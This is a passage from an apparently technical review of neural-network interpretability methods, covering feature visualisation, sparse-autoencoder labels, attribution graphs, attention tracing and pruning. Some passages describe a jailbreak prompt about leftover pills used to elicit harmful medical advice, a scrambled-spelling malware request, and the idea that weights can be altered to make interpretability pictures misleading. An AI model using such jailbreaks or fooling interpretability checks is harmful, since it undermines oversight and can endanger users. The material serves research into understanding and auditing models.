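Defenders of optimised images can reply that nobody should use them as proof. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming claims about it. But some older claims went further, such as the claim that optimisation separates causes from correlates, which is what a confirming experiment would do.

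A second reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that each class contains some function on which the viewer will fail, but it does not show that training tends to produce such functions. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports that people can do better than chance at a related prediction task with these images. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer's habits may happen to suit certain units. The same habits would then fail on other units, and the viewer cannot know in advance which kind they are looking at.

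That is correct, but a similar argument would count against learning about a unit from a thousand photographs, because no finite set of observations determines an unrestricted function's values anywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues do extend their result to top examples. The theorem shows that an optimised image can't justify a general claim about a unit without some further assumption about what trained units are like. The path test is more worrying in practice because it measured a trained network and cast doubt on a natural assumption of this kind, that the image excites a unit in the way photographs do.

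The best reply is that researchers use optimised images alongside other evidence. The case for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 also rests on photographs, artificial curves and hand-set weights, and would hold without the optimised images. In the small network, listing all four inputs with their activations is enough to distinguish h1 from h2, because only h1 responds to a single white pixel. However, additional evidence helps only if it can fail independently, and top examples share some of the weaknesses of optimised images. Someone who controls a model's weights can also make either kind of picture misleading while barely changing the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

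### Matching photographs instead of maximising

Geirhos and colleagues suggested either building networks with a simpler structure or abandoning maximisation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) took the second approach in *VITAL*. They collect reference photographs for a unit and record how strongly each channel in several earlier layers responds to them. They then adjust a synthetic image until its activations in those layers have a spread similar to that of the photographs. An image covered in forty snouts would excite a snout unit, but the method avoids it because it would produce far more high activations than any photograph does.

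*VITAL* compared its images with those of older methods by testing how networks classified them. ResNet50, the network being visualised, assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the *VITAL* images, but to only 29% of MACO's and 21% of those made with the 2017 recipe, although both of those methods had maximised that class's score. The paper also used CLIP, a separate model, to test whether the images were recognisable to a network other than ResNet50. CLIP recognised 67% of the *VITAL* images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. DeepInversion, another method, reached 100% with ResNet50 but only 30% with CLIP.

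These are large gains in recognisability, though Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their method still struggles with complicated spatial arrangements. It is less clear how much faithfulness improved. For a unit inside the network, the reference pictures are patches of photographs that activate it strongly, so the visualisation could include anything that usually accompanies the true cause. To prevent this, the method weights each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit. In one example, this removes a background that activated an earlier channel but didn't matter to an ear detector. The relevance scores come from the same family of methods as heatmaps, though, and the picture can be no more trustworthy than they are. A good score on the path test would also mean less for *VITAL* than for a method that ignores intermediate activations,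 because *VITAL* optimises them directly.

Researchers are also using optimised images to study new kinds of network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts them to latent diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many steps from a compressed version of an image. The search has to take place in that compressed form and account for how a feature's activity varies from step to step.

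### Top examples for language models

Gradient ascent doesn't carry over neatly to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers who study language models mostly rely on top examples instead. They usually collect these examples for the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the basic method of collecting the texts that activate a feature most. A variant cuts unneeded words from each text as long as the feature stays reasonably active. This finds more of the relevant texts, but also more irrelevant ones. Cutting words is an intervention on the input, so it gives some of the protection against correlates that optimisation gives for images.

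Another language model often writes the label. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top examples, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time for 100 neurons of a model designed to be readable, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with equally good predictions and 50% for guessing. Using new passages makes this much better evidence than the top examples alone. The test still favours strong activations, because it picks active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that explanations scored significantly lower on randomly chosen fragments than on a mixture of top and random ones.

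Top examples for text can also make a feature seem to respond to one thing when it responds to another that often appears with it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined a feature whose top examples look like careful reasoning, such as a comparison of options for online courses and a step that subtracts 5 from both sides of an equation. But a plain description of a sculpture, a large cube resting on a wide rectangle, also activates the feature strongly. The feature responds to technical and geometric vocabulary, which is common in worked solutions.

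A label can also be wrong because the feature sometimes stays inactive when the concept is present. Some sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active features at each token and set the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) shows that rewording a text without changing its meaning can push a feature below this cutoff, especially if the feature is rare. The feature's top examples don't show these failures because they include only passages where it activates strongly.

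In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' explanations scored about as well as those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a feature can track a word even if the model doesn't use the feature. As with heatmaps that change little when a model's weights are scrambled, a high average score can't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

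Researchers have to change a feature to find out what it does to the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a feature in a small Qwen model. The feature's top examples were disclaimers of the "as an AI" kind. When asked about itself, the unmodified model produced such disclaimers 87.5% of the time. Strengthening the feature to a high setting reduced the rate to zero, although the feature's label suggests the rate would rise. At half that setting, the model often spoke in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

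The high setting added a vector about two thirds as long as the model's typical activations at that layer. This may well put the model into states it never normally reaches, and only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar switch in a Gemma model, from disclaimers to a collective "we", was cleaner. A planned search through 50 Qwen features found no further coherent switches, but this doesn't show that such switches are rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain that settings strong enough to change Qwen's style had already degraded its text, so the search could hardly have found a coherent switch. They also cite broader evidence from Arad and colleagues, who found that features which score well on what activates them rarely score well on what they do to the output.

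## Diagrams of the path from input to output

A label based on what activates a feature leaves out what the feature does next. An attribution graph shows this for one prompt at a time. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on them and the tokens the model might produce, and each arrow has a number for how much one node contributes to another. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published the version that most later work follows, extending a calculation by Dunefsky and colleagues.

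### Replacing the parts that are hard to draw

A contribution is fairly easy to trace through the residual stream, which only adds things up, or through an attention head whose weights are already known. Tracing it through the MLP layers is difficult because many of their neurons are hard to label, and because the nonlinear function means that a contribution to a neuron's input has no fixed effect on its output. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this, because they find features at one point in the model without describing how the model turns them into the features at the next point.

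A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using the same kind of feature dictionary as a sparse autoencoder. It can therefore stand in for the layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones:

feature activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder weights × residual stream at layer ℓ)

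predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum of the contributions from active features in layers 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU is like ReLU but also turns small positive totals into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and real outputs and penalises features for being active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for a smaller, 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active and an error of 11.5%.

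A model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers is a replacement model. If it runs by itself, the errors of each layer feed into the next and it drifts away from the original. So for each prompt, the researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Fix every attention weight at its recorded value, along with the denominators in the rescaling steps (normalization).
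3. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the recorded output minus the prediction.

On this prompt, the result matches the original model's activations and output exactly, however bad the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder always predicted zero, the error terms would supply everything. The graph therefore shows the error terms as separate nodes, with arrows going out but none coming in. The larger their share of the influence on the answer, the more of the computation the features have missed.

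### Computing an arrow

With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are at the features themselves. One feature's contribution to another's total before JumpReLU is then a simple product:

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

wₛₜ = Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ, summed over the layers ℓ with ℓₛ ≤ ℓ < ℓₜ

The symbols mean the following:

- Aₛₜ is the number on the arrow from the source feature s to the target feature t.
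- aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the weight from s to t.
- ℓₛ and ℓₜ are the layers at which s and t read the residual stream.
- dₛ(ℓ) is the list of numbers that s adds to the stream at layer ℓ for each unit of its activation. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.
- J(ℓ) is a matrix that describes how anything written at the source's position at layer ℓ arrives at the target's position at layer ℓₜ. It covers routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, but not routes through other features.
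- eₜ is the list of weights with which t reads the stream.

Suppose s has an activation of 2 and writes to two layers before t reads the stream, and the products for these layers are 0.3 and 0.1. The weight is their sum, 0.4, and the number on the arrow is the activation times the weight, 0.8. If the other arrows into t add up to 0.5, the total for t is 1.3, and t is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

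Each arrow represents a direct effect, and a chain of arrows represents an indirect one. Ameisen and colleagues score indirect effects by multiplying the arrows' shares along every path, much as CAGE does for sentences. They also prune the graph and group similar features before anyone reads it, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

The units of the small network are already readable, so it needs no transcoder. On the input (1, 0), the arrow from *a* to h1 is 1 × 1 = 1, and so is the arrow from h1 to y. h3 is also active, but its arrow to y is 1 × 0 = 0, so the diagram leaves h3 out. This improves on the brightness picture, in which h1 and h3 looked equally important.

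In a diagram of a language model, the arrows are exact for the local replacement model but are hypotheses about the original model. The earlier diagram of the small network, y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), can serve as a replacement model that needs no error terms. On the input (1, 0), its graph runs from *a* through an "only *a*" feature to y, and both arrows have a value of exactly 1. But the unit that computes "only *a*" in the real network is h3, which contributes nothing. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

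Training the transcoder to match every MLP layer, instead of only the final output, makes this kind of error less likely. The error is still possible because different sets of features can add up to the same layer output.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features using operand plots and found two main parallel paths, along with a third whose precision falls between theirs.

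One path handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which in turn activates features for "the sum ends in 5". The other path handles the approximate size. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to features for a sum of about 92. Neither path determines the answer by itself, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The paths meet in features for "the sum ends in 95", which promote the answer.

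To test this, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original value and measured the effect on everything downstream. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the "about 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the size features did the reverse. These results are good evidence that the two paths are at least partly separate.

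The model's wrong answers are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into them. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. It may have had only the 9 left and added it to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. If suppression simply made the last digit random, at least one of the two answers would fit this explanation about 19% of the time. However, both wrong answers are in the nineties, as we'd expect if a separate path carries the size of the sum.

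### What the tests compare

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model.

The first test compared the replacement model's most likely next token, without error terms, with the original model's. With the largest transcoder, the two matched for about 50% of prompts. The test is hard because an error at any layer can spoil the result, and because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. It is only indirectly relevant to the graphs, which come from the corrected version of the replacement model, whose output always matches the original's.

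The second test compared the graphs with ablations in the original model. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. They ranked the pairs of features by this change and by their influence in the graph, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This is the best general evidence that the graphs describe the original model. But both rankings ignore signs, so a graph that showed one feature raising another when it actually lowers it would score just as well. The researchers also keep attention fixed in their interventions, as the graphs do, so the test can't detect effects that work by changing attention.

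In the third test, the researchers made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original, then compared the results at later layers. One layer later, the normalized squared error was about 0.4 and the cosine similarity was about 0.8, which means the two models' shifts pointed about 37 degrees apart. The errors compounded over later layers, with the direction of the shift getting gradually worse and its size sometimes becoming badly wrong. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects a few layers after a change than for effects many layers later.

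In the case studies, interventions usually confirmed the graphs, but some of these confirmations were almost guaranteed. To suppress a transcoder feature in the original model, researchers subtract its contribution from the MLP outputs. Any feature that takes those outputs as direct input must then change by roughly the amount on the arrow, because the arrow and the intervention are calculated from the same vectors.

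The false replacement for the small network also passes this kind of test. Suppressing its "only *a*" feature on (1, 0) means subtracting 1 from y, so y falls from 1 to 0 as the graph predicts, although the network contains no such mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the indirect effects are the informative ones. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will suppress B almost by construction, but the effect on C depends on what the original model does. The addition experiments are more convincing because suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed features several steps along the path.

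Two other choices made confirmation easier. The researchers often had to push features to negative values to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero did too little. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. They describe the resulting validation as very coarse.

### What the graph leaves out

For the input (1, 0), the graph of the small network contains only *a*, h1 and y, because h2 is inactive. Someone who used this graph to predict what happens when *b* also comes on would expect both h1 and y to rise to 2. But on (1, 1), h2 becomes active and brings y down to 0, so the graph can't explain why the two inputs give different outputs.

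Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar arrangement, in which features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. To find out why the model invents an answer, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but the standard graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". This works if the researcher already suspects which contrast is relevant. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

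The cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps that the original model takes one at a time. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model should answer "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen. Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the seven steps to features in the first layer that write directly to later layers.

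The shorter graph is much easier to read. But if the original model goes back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure. Interrupting the original process halfway would affect the later steps, but the shorter graph doesn't show this.

Error nodes can hide the mechanism entirely. In one test, a user asked for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

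The most serious omission is probably attention. When Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer. The arrow is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without explaining how the model identified option B as correct. In both cases, the important step is selecting where an attention head reads from, and the method takes that selection as given.

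### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain these choices. A head's score for a position comes from multiplying the residual stream at the receiving position, a matrix W that belongs to the head, and the stream at the position it might read from. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

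score = Σ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve the bias and the errors

Here i is a feature at the receiving position and j is a feature at the other position. Their activations are aᵢ and aⱼ, and their directions in the stream are vᵢ and vⱼ. A large positive term means that the pair draws the head's attention to the other position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow, to identify which heads' scores need explaining.

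In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads combine a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" from these heads' score calculation, Claude stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. The origin of those features is only partly clear because error nodes hide some of their inputs.

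Kamath and colleagues also studied how Claude answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads responds when the colour and the fruit fit together, and another set responds when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The original kind of graph would have missed the difference between a colour that fits and one that doesn't, because its arrows start from similar features on "banana" in both cases.

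Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders to do this, so the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. The extension explains a head's attention scores but not its final weights, which depend on how each score compares with the scores at all other positions.

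Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token, and they propose a different way of splitting up the attention scores. Anthropic has since added an interactive viewer for single attention heads, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe in *HeadVis*.

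### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on open models, and described the graphs as partly revealing the steps behind an output. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with results from researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia.

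Several results on other models resembled those on Claude. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's small Gemma-2-2B model activates "Texas" features and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model relies only partly on the intermediate step. In a small Llama model, Hanna and Mueller found features for the ends of clauses. These help determine how the model parses a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and changing them changed how the model continued the sentence.

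Researchers had already used other methods to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Goodfire's graph for this task looked rather different from the earlier account. It contained many narrow features, such as one that is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11 and that promotes larger numbers. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from the way sparse transcoders represent computation.

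Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of inputs and no helix. The transcoders used to build these graphs are trained to preserve information but not geometric structure, so they may break a smooth curve into pieces. Both accounts could be partly right, since a set of features for different parts of a helix might look like a table of special cases.

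Lindsey and colleagues also compare the graphs to "execution traces". One graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but researchers need many graphs to work out how the model adds in general.

The replications show that the method gives sensible results on models from several companies and for people who didn't invent it. They are weaker evidence that any particular graph is faithful, because teams that train the same kind of transcoder will tend to get the same artefacts. Comparisons with other methods are more informative about faithfulness, and they show some disagreement.

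### The same test in an image generator

The method has also spread beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that read images as well as words, again with attention and normalization fixed. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies it to FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text prompts. Its intervention tests are among the most careful so far. In ten experiments, the people who judged the pictures didn't know which intervention had produced them. After each intervention, the rest of the generator ran normally, including attention and the later blocks that the graphs don't cover.

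Each graph explains one feature at one position and one noise-removal step. For image features, text supplied about 90% of the influence at the first of four steps and about 5% at the last, which suggests that changing the text features should matter only early on. As predicted, suppressing the features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none.

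Another graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative arrows to cat features. Mazur and colleagues guessed that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested the idea on 36 pictures per condition. Inverting the feature alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 pictures but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 pictures (36.1%). The combined experiment used weaker settings than the separate ones, so the comparison is not clean, but the weaker settings make the larger effect more impressive.

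They also asked whether a graph picks better targets than simpler methods do. FLUX.1 tends to colour some objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as with a white stop sign. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature in the image together with three text features, and varied only how they chose those three:

| Choice of the three text features | Requested colour appeared | Object destroyed |
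|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Taken from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph method did best on colour, but it did not significantly outperform, in the statistical sense, a simpler method that uses only correlations and picks features often active together with "red". The graph method did destroy the object less often, however. The exception was "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where it destroyed the strawberry every time, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

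This is modest but useful evidence that the arrows contain causal information beyond what activations alone provide. But the interventions were extreme, multiplying activations by −80, and the graphs had large gaps. For features in the image, other features accounted for 46% of the total that the graph was meant to explain, and error nodes accounted for 30%.

### Predicting wrong answers from a graph's shape

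Some researchers use attribution graphs without reading the labels. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones using structural properties of their graphs. Guo, Lin and colleagues took a similar approach in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (May 2026), which is about models that look up documents before answering.

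Guo and colleagues made graphs for answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, merging all the features at each token into one node. For each of three sets of questions, they collected 500 graphs of correct answers and 500 of wrong ones. Graphs of correct answers had longer chains and more connections, while graphs of wrong answers were more fragmented and more often dominated by a single node. A classifier trained on half of the graphs predicted which answers in the other half were correct. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than a simple baseline's.

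The baseline was to ask the Llama model whether its own answer was right. This required no training, whereas the classifier learned from 500 labelled examples per set. A classifier trained on the model's activations, or just on the length of each answer, would have been a fairer baseline.

The result is useful for flagging answers that need checking. But it is an association, even though each arrow in the graphs is a causal hypothesis. Easy questions might tend to produce both well-connected graphs and correct answers, without the connections making the answers correct. The length of the written reasoning could also produce the association, because each token is a node.

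In the small network, the shape of the graph predicts the output perfectly. The graph has one middle unit when the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and y is 1. It has two when the input is (1, 1) and none when it is (0, 0), and y is 0 in both cases. But reducing the (1, 1) graph to one middle unit doesn't make y equal to 1. Removing h2 makes y equal to 2, and removing h1 makes it −2.

Guo and colleagues tested an intervention on 667 questions where the retrieved text mixed relevant passages with distracting ones. In the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the model's own words. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. Changing attention can therefore help, but this isn't evidence that a deeper or better-connected graph causes correct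 answers, because reducing attention to text that contains deliberate distractions might help whatever shape the graph has.

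## When a simplified diagram is still true of the model

An attribution graph is too large to read in full, so researchers prune it, group the remaining features into boxes and name each box. The published figure usually has only a few of these labelled boxes. These steps make the figure easier to read but less faithful to the model, so it can be wrong about the model even if the full graph was right.

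### Pruning

Pruning deletes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. Ameisen and colleagues do it like this:

1. Ignore the sign of every arrow, and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1.
2. Score each node's influence on the output by multiplying the rescaled arrows along each path to the output and adding up the results for all paths.
3. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, normally 80%.
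4. Do the same for the arrows between the nodes that remain, with a share of 98%.

If A is the table of rescaled arrows and I is the identity matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. With the normal settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They picked them by hand to keep the important paths and still get a graph of manageable size.

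Two scores measure how much of the model's computation a graph explains. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than from error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight for the influential ones. The replacement score is stricter: it is the fraction of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. Nodes deleted by pruning count as errors in both scores.

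For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the exchange between size and completeness looks like this:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (normal setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls slowly at first as nodes are removed. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. Still, the smallest graph has two thirds of the largest graph's completeness with a ninth of its nodes.

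It is hard to know what a completeness of 0.70 means for the truth of the picture. On the input (1, 1), h1 sends +2 to y in the small network and h2 sends −2. The two units tie for influence because the ranking ignores signs. Suppose the cutoff falls between them and h2 goes. Half of y's input then comes from a deleted node, while all of h1's input is still accounted for. With a weight of 1 for y and 0.5 for h1,

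completeness = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

That score is close to the acronym graph's at the normal setting, but the remaining graph implies that y is 2 when it is actually 0. Completeness measures how much of the influence the graph includes, so a graph can score fairly well while missing the one node that reverses the answer.

### Boxes and labels

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues group features that play a similar role on the prompt into a "supernode", drawn as one box. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model should write "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitals. These differences don't matter for completing the acronym, which depends on the word starting with D. All three features promote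 the same later features, so they go in one box.

The researchers grouped features by hand, putting together those that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens or had similar arrows, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the features in a box to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. Some of the groupings would look odd outside the prompt. For example, the box for "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

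The arrows between boxes are averages. For each feature in the receiving box, the researchers work out how much of its input comes from the sending box, then average over the features, giving more weight to those that depend mostly on input from outside their own box. Suppose one feature gets 80% of its input from outside, including 60% from the sending box, and another gets 20% from outside, including 10% from the sending box. The arrow is then

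(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5

A viewer who sees this arrow can't tell that one of the two features hardly depends on the sending box at all.

Labelling features also requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from top examples alone. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, and they could tell the difference only from the operand plots. They suspect similar mistakes are more common on topics such as refusals, where no such plot exists.

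A label can also suggest a single component where the model has many. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, so readers can't assume that it represents the same features in two figures.

The obvious check on a finished figure is whether the boxes in it are enough to produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure this, because their figures leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a maths problem" on an addition prompt, and so would inevitably do badly. Leaving these parts out is reasonable, but the completeness scores apply only to the pruned graphs, and nobody has a comparable number for the diagrams most readers see.

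### Automating the boxes

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the manual grouping and labelling with an automatic procedure and applied it to graphs of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder.

For each neuron and prompt, the system calculates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. It then compares neurons on both lists. If x is the similarity of their inputs and y is the similarity of their effects, with negative similarities set to zero, the overall similarity is

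2xy / (x + y)

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an effect similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons with opposite effects get a score of 0. The system averages each pair's scores over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then feeds the averages to a standard clustering method. A person still chooses the number of groups.

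To label a group, one language model generates a candidate description from the two lists. Another model predicts the numbers from the description alone. The system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real numbers.

Arora and colleagues tested the neuron groups on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for simpler clustering methods. But the groups were not well separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

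The system and an expert each labelled eight groups that people had put together by hand. Their descriptions of inputs did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 for the system and 0.78 for the expert. The system did better on effects (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the system somewhat, because it could submit the best of 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring.

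They also removed each group and reran the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without a group for the first token of a capital city's name, the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. These effects fit the labels well, though removing most of the other groups had little effect.

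A second test was harder. It used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training was meant to prevent. The user complains about "ridiculous advice", mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues removed or doubled the activations of several groups and measured how often the answer was harmful, with 50 answers per condition:

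| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no change) | – | 28% | 28% |
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

In the first two groups, thirteen neurons seem to account for much of the model's caution, although removing them also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The last two groups show that a label can mislead readers about what a group does. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, when most people would expect it to make them more common. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the frequency of harmful answers.

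Arora and colleagues also measured how each group's contribution correlated with harmful answers across about 150 variants of the prompt. For three of the five groups, including these two, the sign of the correlation wrongly predicted the effect of removing the group. So although automated grouping takes less work and is more consistent, someone still has to run the intervention before trusting the name on a box.

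### Testing a simple model against a network

The tests described so far change one box at a time and look for a plausible effect. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a whole simplified diagram is true of a network. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply it to explaining AI models. In this theory, a simple causal model is true of a network if matching interventions have matching results, meaning that changing a variable in the simple model gives the same output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

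*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) breaks a common type of abstraction into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Similar steps produce a published figure. Pruning leaves nodes out, a supernode merges features, and a label such as "Texas" treats many levels of activation as simply "on". An important difference is that pruning discards a node's effects along with the node, while the theory keeps the effects of an omitted variable by building them into the remaining connections.

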